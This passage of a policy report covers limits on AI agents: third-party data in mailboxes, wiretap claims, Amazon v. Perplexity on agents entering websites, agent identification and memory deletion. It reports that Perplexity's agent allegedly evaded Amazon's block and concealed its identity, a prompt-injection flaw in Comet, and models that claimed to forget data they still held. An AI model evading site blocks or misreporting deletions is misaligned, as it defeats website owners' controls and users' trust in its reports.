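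Data-protection law is these people's main protection in Europe. The employee's consent covers only the employee, so the employer needs another legal basis for what the assistant does with the 800 correspondents' data. Employers will often rely on legitimate interest, which the AEPD says requires a clearly identified interest, processing that is necessary for it, and a judgement that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Access to the whole mailbox may fail the necessity requirement. If searching the organiser's messages is enough to book the trip, the employer can hardly argue that the assistant needed everyone else's.

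The employer's duty to inform people applies even if it has no direct relationship with them. The ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people do not know their data is being used, so they cannot exercise their rights. If an outside AI service receives personal data, the AEPD expects the organisation to inform both the users and the people the data describes. It would be unreasonable to write to 800 correspondents about one hotel booking. The GDPR makes an exception where informing people would take disproportionate effort, but the employer must then protect them in other ways, such as publishing the information. Narrow access also reduces this burden, because the employer then has only the organiser to inform.

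An agent that handles live conversations may also unlawfully intercept or record them. In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally permits interception if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California is stricter. Section 632 of its Penal Code forbids recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications without the consent of all parties. Section 631 forbids unauthorised interception of communications in transit, so it fits a live transcript better than an old message that an assistant retrieves from a mailbox.

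*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) summarises the complaint in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a case in the federal court for northern California about an AI notetaker for meetings. Granola's software allegedly captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no visible bot joins the call, and the company allegedly advertises this as an advantage. The plaintiff argues that people cannot consent to a notetaker they do not know about. Granola offers chat messages and video watermarks that notify the other participants, but the customer has to switch them on. The plaintiff also alleges that, on some subscription plans, the company uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, and that participants without an account cannot opt out.

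Granola's customer presumably consented, which would normally be enough under the federal act. The complaint argues that the alleged violations of California law and other laws count as the separate wrong that defeats this consent. If the court accepts that argument, one participant's agreement will offer little protection in states that require everyone's. These are only allegations so far, but an employer can avoid the dispute by making the notice automatic and switching the notetaker off if anyone objects.

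A suit about mailboxes, *Thele v. Google*, has had less success. The plaintiffs complained that Google had switched on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. Bleicher and Landis report that the court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed, or explained how it had concretely harmed them. They also could not seek an injunction, because they could turn the features off. The judge allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, and they have done so. Someone who had emailed the mailbox's owner would find it at least as hard to prove what an agent had read. But the court's reason for refusing an injunction would apply less easily to them, because they cannot change the settings of someone else's mailbox.

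Agents that work from screenshots can also capture other people by accident, such as the participants in a video call or a colleague whose chat message pops up during the booking. Data-protection law covers such images if the people in them are identifiable. The employee can prevent most of this by closing other windows or giving the agent a separate screen.

### Signs that access is too broad

The ICO describes poorly implemented systems as ones with no clear purpose, connections to databases that their tasks do not need, or no means to secure access, monitor activity and stop it. Its analysis, the AEPD's advice and the experiments suggest several signs that a reviewer can look for:

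- The stated purpose would fit almost any task, as "improving productivity" does.
- The only reason for connecting a source is that it might be useful later.
- The agent can open a whole account although it uses one folder, or can edit and delete although it only needs to read.
- The permission has no end date, or nobody has reviewed it since the software gained new functions.
- Logs show the agent requesting all fields when it uses two, or opening private accounts for facts that are public.
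- Nobody can say whose data the source contains besides the user's.
- Nobody can see what the agent is reading or cut off its access during a task.

A reviewer who suspects that a permission is too broad can remove it and run the task again on test data. If the agent still completes the task correctly, it did not need the permission.

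## Limiting which websites and services it may enter

The travel assistant must go outside the employer's own systems to complete the booking, because other companies sell the tickets and the room on their websites. The employee has an account with a hotel chain and may book there at any time. That permission does not necessarily extend to the assistant, since the hotel owns the server and made its agreement with a person.

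American courts have been ruling on programs that visit other people's websites since 2000, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on an AI agent for the first time. It concluded that, on the facts of that case, the AI company probably had not broken the hacking statutes, because the shopper using the agent had entered the site, not the company. The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested, and the site could still forbid agents by contract.

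### The older American cases

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court ordered an auction-comparison service to stop using a program that produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The ruling relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property, in this case servers, against interference. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how websites should treat agents, describes why this claim is now hard to win. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had e-mailed tens of thousands of its employees, because his messages had neither damaged nor impaired its servers, and an agent making one hotel booking would hardly impair a server either.

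*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is closer to the travel assistant. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and caused promotional messages to go out. Facebook told it to stop, but it continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held it liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute. The users' permission was not enough once Facebook had refused access.

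The Supreme Court then narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to search a number-plate database that he was allowed to use for his work. The court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to see. A website's rule against opening its pages with automated tools looks more like a limit on use than a block on access, though *Van Buren* did not decide that question.

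The company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data open to everyone is not access "without authorization" under hacking law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles, and that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. A website that cannot use hacking law may therefore still win a claim for breach of its terms of service.

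### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. It runs on the user's own computer, as other browsers do, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, the work proceeds like this:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
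3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction on how to navigate the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers determine the steps, but only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. If the user has logged in, the activity looks to Amazon like a customer using their own account.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. The complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product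 to an existing delivery. It also objected that Comet was evading identification, and that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security.

The last objection was central to the dispute. Amazon wanted Comet to identify the agent in its user-agent string, the line of text that tells a website which browser is visiting. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that Amazon could then have blocked it. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the site, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. An agent that identified itself would thus have lost access to every customer account. Perplexity declined to identify the agent this way, and Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a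 similar California statute.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in northern California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). She treated these as separate permissions, much as the Ninth Circuit had in *Power Ventures*. By 17 March the Ninth Circuit had paused the order for the length of the appeal (Weld, 2026, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*).

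On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction. They found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they did not decide whether it needed Amazon's permission. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the opinion, written by Judge Milan D. Smith Jr., in detail.

The judges followed *Van Buren* in taking "access" to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one. They found that Perplexity's own machines had not done this, since they never communicated directly with Amazon's. The Assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

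The judges also rejected the remaining possibility, that Perplexity used the tool to enter. They concluded that the user did so, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. This seems the weakest part of the reasoning. The statutory definition of "whoever" that the opinion cites rules out the Assistant as the intruder, but it includes companies and so does not rule out Perplexity. Arguably, the user chose only the task, and Perplexity's servers chose the clicks that carried it out. The opinion gives little guidance on how many of those choices a company may make before it counts as the one using the tool to enter.

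The judges also relied on lenity, the principle that courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Lenity applied in this civil suit because the CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the concern that Amazon's reading "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping Perplexity get in. The judges doubted that Congress meant a law against hacking to do this.

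The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer's logical or memory functions, but liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. They considered a worse shopping experience an abstract injury that customers would blame on the Assistant they had chosen, and they found the cybersecurity evidence limited. They added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

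EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief on how the browser works, called this the right conclusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed it because journalists and researchers use automated tools to study platforms. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines had also filed briefs.

**After the ruling.** Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case continued in the trial court. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the accusation is that Perplexity told the judges something its own servers contradicted. This is only an allegation, but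 it could matter a great deal because the appeal depended on what those servers do.

Amazon had meanwhile begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because the agent can use securely stored details without seeing them. Constantin observes that in both disputes Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

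### What the ruling leaves open

The opinion is an early assessment of who would probably win, and the judges limited it to "access" under the two statutes on the record before them. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", they wrote. Other statutes may apply, and a different agent could lead to a different result even under the CFAA, so Rijo's claim that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar" overstates the opinion's effect.

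Much of the legal risk depends on where the agent runs. Some agents work in a browser on the provider's own servers, which contact the website directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that these agents carry more risk, as do agents over which the company has greater control. If a hosted agent entered a website on the provider's behalf, a court would have to address the question the Ninth Circuit avoided, and the website would have a good argument under *Power Ventures* that the customer's permission is not enough.

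The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the one who enters the website, so a website might try to sue the user instead. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. A hacking claim against an ordinary customer looks weak, because the judges were keen to spare users from criminal liability and because, after *Van Buren*, customers who open their own accounts are hardly entering a forbidden part of the system. The claim would be stronger against someone who had seen a notice like Amazon's and sent the agent back in disguise.

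A contract claim is more plausible. In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon may still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users". The employee accepted the hotel's terms when opening the account, and if those terms forbid agents, the employee breaches them by sending the assistant. The hotel is unlikely to sue over one room, but it could close the account. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X has threatened to ban any user who experiments with this kind of automated access.

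Websites also have claims against the companies that make agents. Besides trespass, Wilson Sonsini mentions tortious interference, which can cover inducing someone to break a contract, and the federal ban on bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. For some of these claims, Perplexity's alleged 24-hour workaround might be more damaging than anything the appeals court considered. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A company that keeps helping its customers avoid a website's blocks may be liable even if the customers operate the software.

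### How a website can tell an agent from a person

All these claims are easier to make if the website has told agents what it allows and can recognise them when they arrive.

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the pages it asks automated programs not to fetch. The site can set different rules for different programs, but compliance is voluntary. Pattison and colleagues write that most scrapers, which copy web pages in bulk, still respect the file, but that early AI agents, including PerplexityBot, did not. The file suits a crawler that reads thousands of pages better than an assistant that books one room, because it can ask programs not to fetch the checkout page but cannot express a rule such as "agents may book if the guest has approved the price".

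A visitor's software identifies itself to a website with a user-agent string, but the string is only text, and any program can call itself Chrome. Search Engine Journal notes that visits by AI browsers such as Comet are often indistinguishable from a person's visit in an ordinary browser built on Chromium, the software behind Chrome. If websites use the string mainly to turn agents away, agents that identify themselves lose access while disguised agents keep it. Identification therefore works only where honest agents get something in return.

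A cryptographic signature makes the label hard to forge. The agent's provider publishes a public key, and its software signs each request with the matching secret key. The signature usually covers the website's address and the time, so that nobody can reuse it on another site or at a later time. The website checks the signature against the public key. Engineers at the IETF are working on a common format for this, called Web Bot Auth, based on an existing standard for signing web requests. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, has also proposed ways to recognise agents that identify themselves properly.

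A valid signature proves which key signed the request, but not that the employee asked for the booking. Showing that takes a delegation credential of the kind NIST recommends. Signatures also don't expose disguised agents, so they are much better for admitting known agents than for keeping unknown ones out. A website could refuse all unsigned visits, but it would also turn away its human customers, whose visits are unsigned.

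| Signal | What it tells the other side | What it can enforce | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which pages the website asks programs to avoid | Nothing by itself | Stop a program that ignores it |
| User-agent string | What the visitor calls itself | Rules for visitors that tell the truth | Expose a false name |
| Cryptographic signature | Whose key signed the request | Separate rules for each known provider | Prove the user's wishes or detect an unsigned agent |
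| Login, bot test or rate limit | Whether the visitor has passed a check or is making too many requests | Refusal of the page | Reliably separate a customer from an agent using the customer's browser |

Only the method in the last row blocks visitors, and it does so imperfectly. Websites look for signs of automation, such as an internet address with a bad reputation, traces of a browser running without a screen, or requests at an inhuman speed. Agents that work through an ordinary browser leave fewer of these traces, and Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers find a way round each new defence. A barrier can still have legal value even if somebody gets past it. Ropes & Gray advises businesses that the CFAA best protects data behind clear technological gates, and that they should rely mainly on contract terms and technical measures for pages any logged-in customer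 can open.

### Choosing sites for the travel assistant

An employer can give the assistant a short list of permitted websites and have the browser refuse every other address, without waiting for the courts to finish. A trip needs perhaps one rail company, one airline and two hotel sites. Somebody should read each site's terms and note whether they allow agents, whether that is only on public pages, and whether the company offers an official interface for automated bookings. Such an interface is usually the safest choice, because the seller has agreed to the automation and can limit what the agent does.

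If the terms restrict agents to public pages, the assistant can compare prices there and leave the employee to log in and book. If the terms do not mention agents, the employer must judge whether to use the assistant on the site. The assistant should then at least identify itself where it can and make roughly as many requests as a person would. It should never imitate a human visitor to get past a block. Once a website's owner has refused the assistant access, by an on-screen notice or a letter, the assistant should stop and hand the task to the employee. In *Power Ventures*, a company was held liable for continuing after such a refusal.

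Choosing between a local and a hosted agent is harder, because the design that is safer under American hacking law can be riskier for privacy. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit, which favours a browser on the user's machine. But that browser may be logged in to everything the employee uses. Search Engine Journal reports that Brave, a rival browser company, had described a prompt-injection weakness in Comet that could let attackers reach data in other open tabs. A local agent also sends screenshots to the provider, so account data does not stay on the user's machine. The separate browser profile that limits what a screen-reading agent sees also removes much of this conflict between legal safety and privacy.

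### Should websites have to admit agents?

Pattison and colleagues think the law now gives websites too much freedom to refuse agents. They wrote three weeks before the Ninth Circuit's ruling, when the March injunction seemed to be making agents get authorisation from both the user and the platform. The ruling removes that injunction, but most of their argument still applies because websites can still exclude agents by contract and technical means. They propose three principles.

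Under **delegation**, people who may use a service may ordinarily use it through an agent acting on their behalf, and there is a strong presumption against blocking the agent. The agent relies on the user's entitlement and needs none of its own, just as a person who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority. The agent can also be compared to a browser, which websites do not normally choose for their visitors.

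For **transparency**, websites should disclose which agents they block or slow down, and why, and agents should identify themselves and the person who authorised them. Where people may read a page anonymously, the agent could withhold the person's name and show only that somebody has authorised it.

Under **proportional restriction**, a website may limit agents only to prevent a concrete risk, shown by evidence from incidents or safety tests. The restriction must reduce that risk, be the mildest measure that achieves this, and do no more harm than good. Server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties can justify a limit. In exceptional cases, so can the wish to keep a support group for humans only. A website may not limit agents to protect its own agent from competition. Nor may it do so to protect advertising revenue, since people are free to use ad blockers.

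Neither side in the Amazon dispute meets this standard. Perplexity violated the transparency principle by concealing the agent. Amazon's terms bar even agents that identify themselves from every account. Its complaint about combined deliveries looks like a commercial preference, but its concern about stored passwords does justify some restriction.

One objection to the proposal is the traffic that agents create. Websites have told the researchers that an agent answering a single query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. At that rate, if one visitor in a hundred switched to an agent, total traffic would rise by 19%. However, the proposal allows limits based on the cost of this traffic, and agents acting for users are not yet the main burden. By one estimate based on Cloudflare's data, scrapers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as those agents in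 2025. A stronger objection is that a scraper can pretend to be somebody's assistant, so the delegation principle depends on reliable identification, which websites do not yet have.

Fraud and security are a more serious problem. Pattison and colleagues answer that they defend only agents with authenticated credentials that stay within the scope of their task. But an agent hijacked by prompt injection can leave that scope while keeping its valid credentials. A hotel that notices strange bookings at night cannot wait for proof that no milder measure would work. A workable rule would have to let websites block agents first and justify the block soon afterwards.

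Volunteers face a similar problem of scale. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began to edit and create Wikipedia pages. When reviewers asked, it said it was an AI, and they banned it, as the proposal would allow. Reviewers can manage one such agent, but hundreds could exhaust them.

The remaining objection is that websites own their servers and may choose their terms. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that American companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Amazon similarly argues that fairness requires shopping agents to operate openly and respect a website's decision not to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. Pattison and colleagues reply that they want to change the law, and that it already tolerates screen readers and ad blockers, which also stand between a website and its visitor. That comparison is imperfect because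 those tools do not usually buy things or send the page to another company.

They also argue that a website may stop customers from lending an account to a friend, who would otherwise have to pay, but that an agent takes no such private benefit. Its provider may benefit, however, if its terms let it collect shopping histories. The researchers would regard such collection as exceeding the user's delegation, which is consistent with their argument, but a hotel cannot see what the provider keeps. Goldman seems right that websites need the power to keep out hostile visitors and will also claim more of it than they need. The case for a duty to admit agents is fairly strong for a platform that customers can hardly avoid, but weak for a small hotel with many competitors, since the employee can book elsewhere.

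The researchers' suggestions for current law are more modest than their principles. They think the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, could treat secret blocking as deception if it affects which services people pay for. That would force websites to be open about their rules but leave them free to choose those rules.

### European competition rules and China's double consent

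The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires a few very large companies, the makers of designated operating systems, to give rival services free and effective access to the same phone features that their own services use. A maker may protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified. Pattison and colleagues want a similar standard for websites. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what the access requirement means for Google's Android, including the features available to Google's own assistant, Gemini.

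The Act makes WhatsApp exchange messages with rival messaging services that request it, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service. So when Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude general-purpose AI chatbots, the Commission turned to the ordinary ban on abusing a dominant position. It opened an investigation in December 2025, and in February 2026 told Meta that it intended to order interim measures. The two procedures could help a rival assistant reach the employee's phone or chat window, but neither obliges a hotel or a shop to let agents into its website.

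In China, the debate has centred on assistants that operate other companies' apps. ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone in December 2025. The assistant read the screen and tapped through apps as a person would. Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function and restricted the assistant's use in financial apps.

The dispute drew attention to a proposed rule of double consent, under which an assistant may operate an app only if both the user and the app's operator agree. A Beijing court had taken a related approach to data in *Weibo v. Maimai* (2016), requiring consent from both the platform and its users before another company could take user data through the platform's interface. Supporters of double consent argue that an app's operator has to deal with fraud and leaks and should know when software is operating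 the app. Critics object that the rule would let the operator of a dominant app shut out any assistant that competes with its own.

Judge Chesney's injunction would have had much the same effect in the United States, at least for accounts behind a password. Under the European rules for phones, by contrast, the company that controls the system has to justify a refusal. A double-consent rule would also have to specify whether silence counts as consent. Many small hotels have probably never considered whether to admit agents. If their silence counts as refusal, the travel assistant could use few sites beyond those of large companies that have signed agreements with its provider. If it counts as consent, each hotel has to find out that agents are visiting before it can object.

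## Limiting what it may remember

When an employer disconnects the mailbox after the trip, the assistant keeps whatever it has already stored, so its memory needs separate limits. For example, if the organiser mentioned a recent operation in the invitation and the assistant stored this in May, it could bring it up in November, long after it lost access to the message.

These limits are feasible because an agent's memory of its tasks is stored in files and databases outside the language model, where people can, at least in principle, inspect and delete it. The AEPD treats this working memory separately from the logs that people use to check an agent.

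### Kinds of memory

Short-term memory lasts for one run of the agent's cycle, and long-term memory carries over to later runs. The AEPD divides long-term memory into semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for past events and procedural memory for procedures.

| Kind | What it holds | In the travel example | A common way to store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Messages, results and steps of the current task | The invitation and the train times found so far | Text that goes to the model with each request, shortened to a summary when it grows too long |
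| Facts | Details about users and other people, often as a profile | The employee prefers trains | Database fields or short notes |
| Past events | Earlier tasks and how they went | A hotel cancelled last year's booking | Records of past runs, which the program shows the model as examples |
| Procedures | Rules for doing a task | Check the cancellation terms before paying | A file of instructions, which the agent may revise itself |

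A program can easily look up a note by date or title, but to find notes by meaning, it first converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding or encoding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can encode a new request and fetch the closest entries. A search for "hotel for the May conference" may find a note about "the organiser's accommodation tips", though the two share almost no words. Such a search can also bring up the data of people who have nothing to do with the task, because a passage can be similar in meaning to the request even if the agent has no need or permission to use it.

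### Whether to store anything

An agent booking a single trip needs only short-term memory. Where the purpose allows, the AEPD recommends that organisations switch off long-term memory by default or let users do so, if necessary only for particular high-risk steps. This also prevents an attacker's instruction from carrying over into the next task. The agency notes that telling an agent to ignore stored data is not equivalent, because the data remain stored and the model might still use them. *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece on privacy engineering, similarly calls for memory that is optional, bounded and visible to the user.

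If the employer does want long-term memory, it can check for each possible entry whether a future task would go worse without it. "Prefers trains" is worth storing, because the employee would otherwise have to repeat it before every trip. The assistant doesn't need to store the organiser's private telephone number, because it can read the number in the invitation for as long as it needs to.

### What counts as relevant, and for how long

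The AEPD expects a clear policy on what is relevant for each purpose. Fixed rules can enforce part of it, for example by rejecting anything that looks like a password, and a language model can apply the rest. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agent memory, describes a language-model filter. Under the policy "Do not retain the user's health information", the filter drops a note about a medication schedule before storage.

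The filter can only keep or drop whole entries. If the agent writes "must be home by Thursday for a hospital appointment", the filter must either keep both the deadline and the appointment or drop both. It works better if the agent stores one fact per entry, in this case only "must be home by Thursday".

Stored entries can also be wrong. The AEPD warns of feedback loops in which an agent stores its own output and later builds on it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) found one way this can happen in simulated conversations. The model summarizing the sessions had instructions to record only what the user said, but it also included details that the agent had introduced and the user had not corrected. An employer can reduce this problem by having the software mark each entry as something the employee said, something the assistant read, or a guess.

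The AEPD also recommends a strict retention period for each category of data. The assistant's working text could be deleted at the end of the session, the trip details once the employer has settled the expenses, and a preference after a year without use. Receipts that the employer must keep for tax purposes belong in its accounts, which the assistant does not search.

A retention period has to end in deletion. Some memory systems have a "forgetting" function that only ranks old entries lower, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that the right query can still retrieve them.

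### One shared store or several

The AEPD describes four levels at which an organisation can keep information: the whole organisation, one purpose, one case and one user. The employer's travel policy belongs at the organisation level, and the list of booking sites that accept agents belongs at the purpose level. The dates of this trip belong at the case level, and the employee's preference for trains belongs at the user level. An organisation can also keep everything in one store and let the agent choose what to use.

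The AEPD's customer-service example shows the danger of a shared store. An agent keeps a customer's complaint because it may help with similar ones. The AEPD asks whether the organisation needs past customers' personal data for this, and what entitles it to process those data again to serve someone else. Suppose the first customer explained that a late parcel contained medicine. When a second customer complains about a late parcel, a search by meaning can bring up the first customer's name, address and illness. Even if the agent repeats none of this, it has used the first customer's data to serve the second.

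| Arrangement | What the agent can find when the second customer writes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One shared store | The first complaint and everything else in the organisation's memory | Relies entirely on the agent's choice |
| Separate store for each purpose | The first complaint, but not staff travel records | Does not protect customers from each other |
| Separate store for each purpose, customer and case | Only the second customer's own complaint | The agent cannot learn from earlier cases |
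| Separate stores plus shared lessons without personal data | The second complaint and a note that one courier is often late | Somebody has to check that the lessons identify nobody |

The last arrangement seems best for most customer service, because the agent can usually learn from a complaint without knowing who made it. The AEPD would also keep what the agent remembers about a user out of decisions that the organisation's policy should govern. For example, a stored note that an employee "always travels first class" should not override the employer's travel rules.

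*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of arranging agents in 265 invented workplace scenarios, all of which an agent system could complete without improper disclosure. On average across eight models, a single agent with everyone's data passed on 36.8% of the facts that were inappropriate for the task. The average fell to 19.0% when each user had a separate agent that had to ask the others for information. Separate agents also gathered fewer of the necessary facts. With Claude Fable 5.1, for example, the share fell from 98.7% to 67.5%.

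The researchers then gave the separate agents memory, using GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had a private store and could also read and write a shared one. This raised the share of necessary facts by 14 to 25 percentage points, depending on the strictness of the privacy instruction. But the share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong users rose from 15–28% to 36–50%. The agents sent each other fewer messages and left the information in memory, where others could read it. An organisation that separates its agents but gives them a shared memory can therefore lose much of the protection that separation provides.

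### Deleting one message

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) warns that agents with persistent memory can combine data from many sources into comprehensive profiles, and that rights such as access and erasure would be "very difficult to achieve". The AEPD insists that using an agent should not reduce these rights, so an organisation has to design the agent's memory so that people can still exercise them.

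Suppose the organiser asks the employer to delete the invitation and everything derived from it. The employer normally has a month to respond, and it may keep anything the law requires it to, such as an invoice. By then the invitation may exist in five forms.

| Form | Can the employer have it deleted? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | Yes, though backups may take longer | Search every folder, the bin and the archive |
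| Summary in the agent's memory | Yes, if the software recorded which messages it came from | List all entries derived from the message, then search for the same facts in other words |
| Encoding of the message or summary | Yes, but some databases only hide it at first | Look up the entry by its identifier and ask the supplier when hidden entries disappear |
| Copy at an outside service | Yes at a processor; a company that is a controller in its own right decides for itself | Ask for written confirmation and compare it with the contract and the retention settings |
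| Model trained on the message | Not reliably | Test questions can show that the data are still there, but cannot prove that they are gone |

Summaries are easy to overlook when deleting a secret from an agent's memory. In the experiments for *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which proposes a way to delete derived memories, the small model that wrote the memory copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into new entries. Related messages can also reveal a secret. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets, each with a trail of evidence. After a language model had chosen ten further messages to delete, a reader could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets from what remained, depending on the setup.

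The software can trace derived entries if it records their sources from the start. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes a graph that links each message to those it depends on. *Forget the Lineage* adds encryption and computes each summary's key from the keys of the messages it is based on, so destroying one message's key makes every summary that draws on that message unreadable. An attacker with all the files and the current keys recovered all 35 secrets after ordinary deletion, 22 when the keys were not linked this way, and none when they were.

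This method destroys a lot of information that didn't need to be deleted if summaries are broad. In one typical design, where each summary drew on more than a hundred conversation turns, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories. A summary of 137 turns has about a 25% chance (0.99^137) of containing none of the deleted turns, while a summary of ten turns has about a 90% chance. An employer that keeps a separate memory for each trip therefore loses less when it has to delete something.

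A search can use the encoding to find the entry, and software can sometimes reconstruct parts of the text from it, so the encoding is not anonymous even though it consists of numbers. Deletion is therefore incomplete if it removes the readable note but leaves the encoding.

**Outside copies** might be held by the hotel and the company that runs the language model. The GDPR requires the employer to tell recipients about the deletion unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, so the employer needs a record of who they are. The AEPD notes that an outside processor may have kept the data in its logs or in the memory of its own agents. It advises organisations to choose model services that do not store the content of requests, which leaves far fewer copies to track down.

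**A trained model** consists of billions of numbers that training adjusts together. It has no separate entry for the message, and nobody can identify which numbers hold the information about the organiser's operation. The provider can train a new model without the message, at great expense, or try to suppress the information in the existing one. The only practical safeguard is to keep such messages out of training.

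The employer should not rely on asking the assistant to forget. Ohrimenko found that current models failed to delete information on request, even when they replied that they had forgotten it. The memory's design may be the cause. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) compares memory systems, including one that can overwrite a note but never delete it, and another that updates its memory only after the conversation, too late for the request to take effect. Deleting the entry directly from the store and then testing the result is safer.

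Goel and colleagues test deletion by asking the agent the same question before and after a deletion request. They count a success only if the agent knew the answer beforehand, since an agent that never learned a fact would otherwise seem to have forgotten it. The employer can run the same test, and should also ask indirect questions, such as whether the organiser needs help with luggage.

### Ireland's statement on training

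Several global technology companies have dropped plans to train AI models on data taken from private messages through agents and other personalised tools, according to the *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December by Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The commission had raised concerns with the companies in the preceding weeks and obtained "clear commitments" that they would not train on private communications.

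The commission says such training seriously intrudes on the privacy of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. It will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments and take further action if necessary.

The commission is less absolute about special category data, such as health data. Companies may not use these data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several have promised not to use them, but talks on this and other issues continue. The commission also warns of significant risks when people connect agents to apps or services that hold such data, whether or not the data are used for training.

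The commission reminds people that they can opt out of model training and encourages them to read the companies' policies. The outright promise about private communications protects the 800 correspondents better than an opt-out, because they do not have to do anything.

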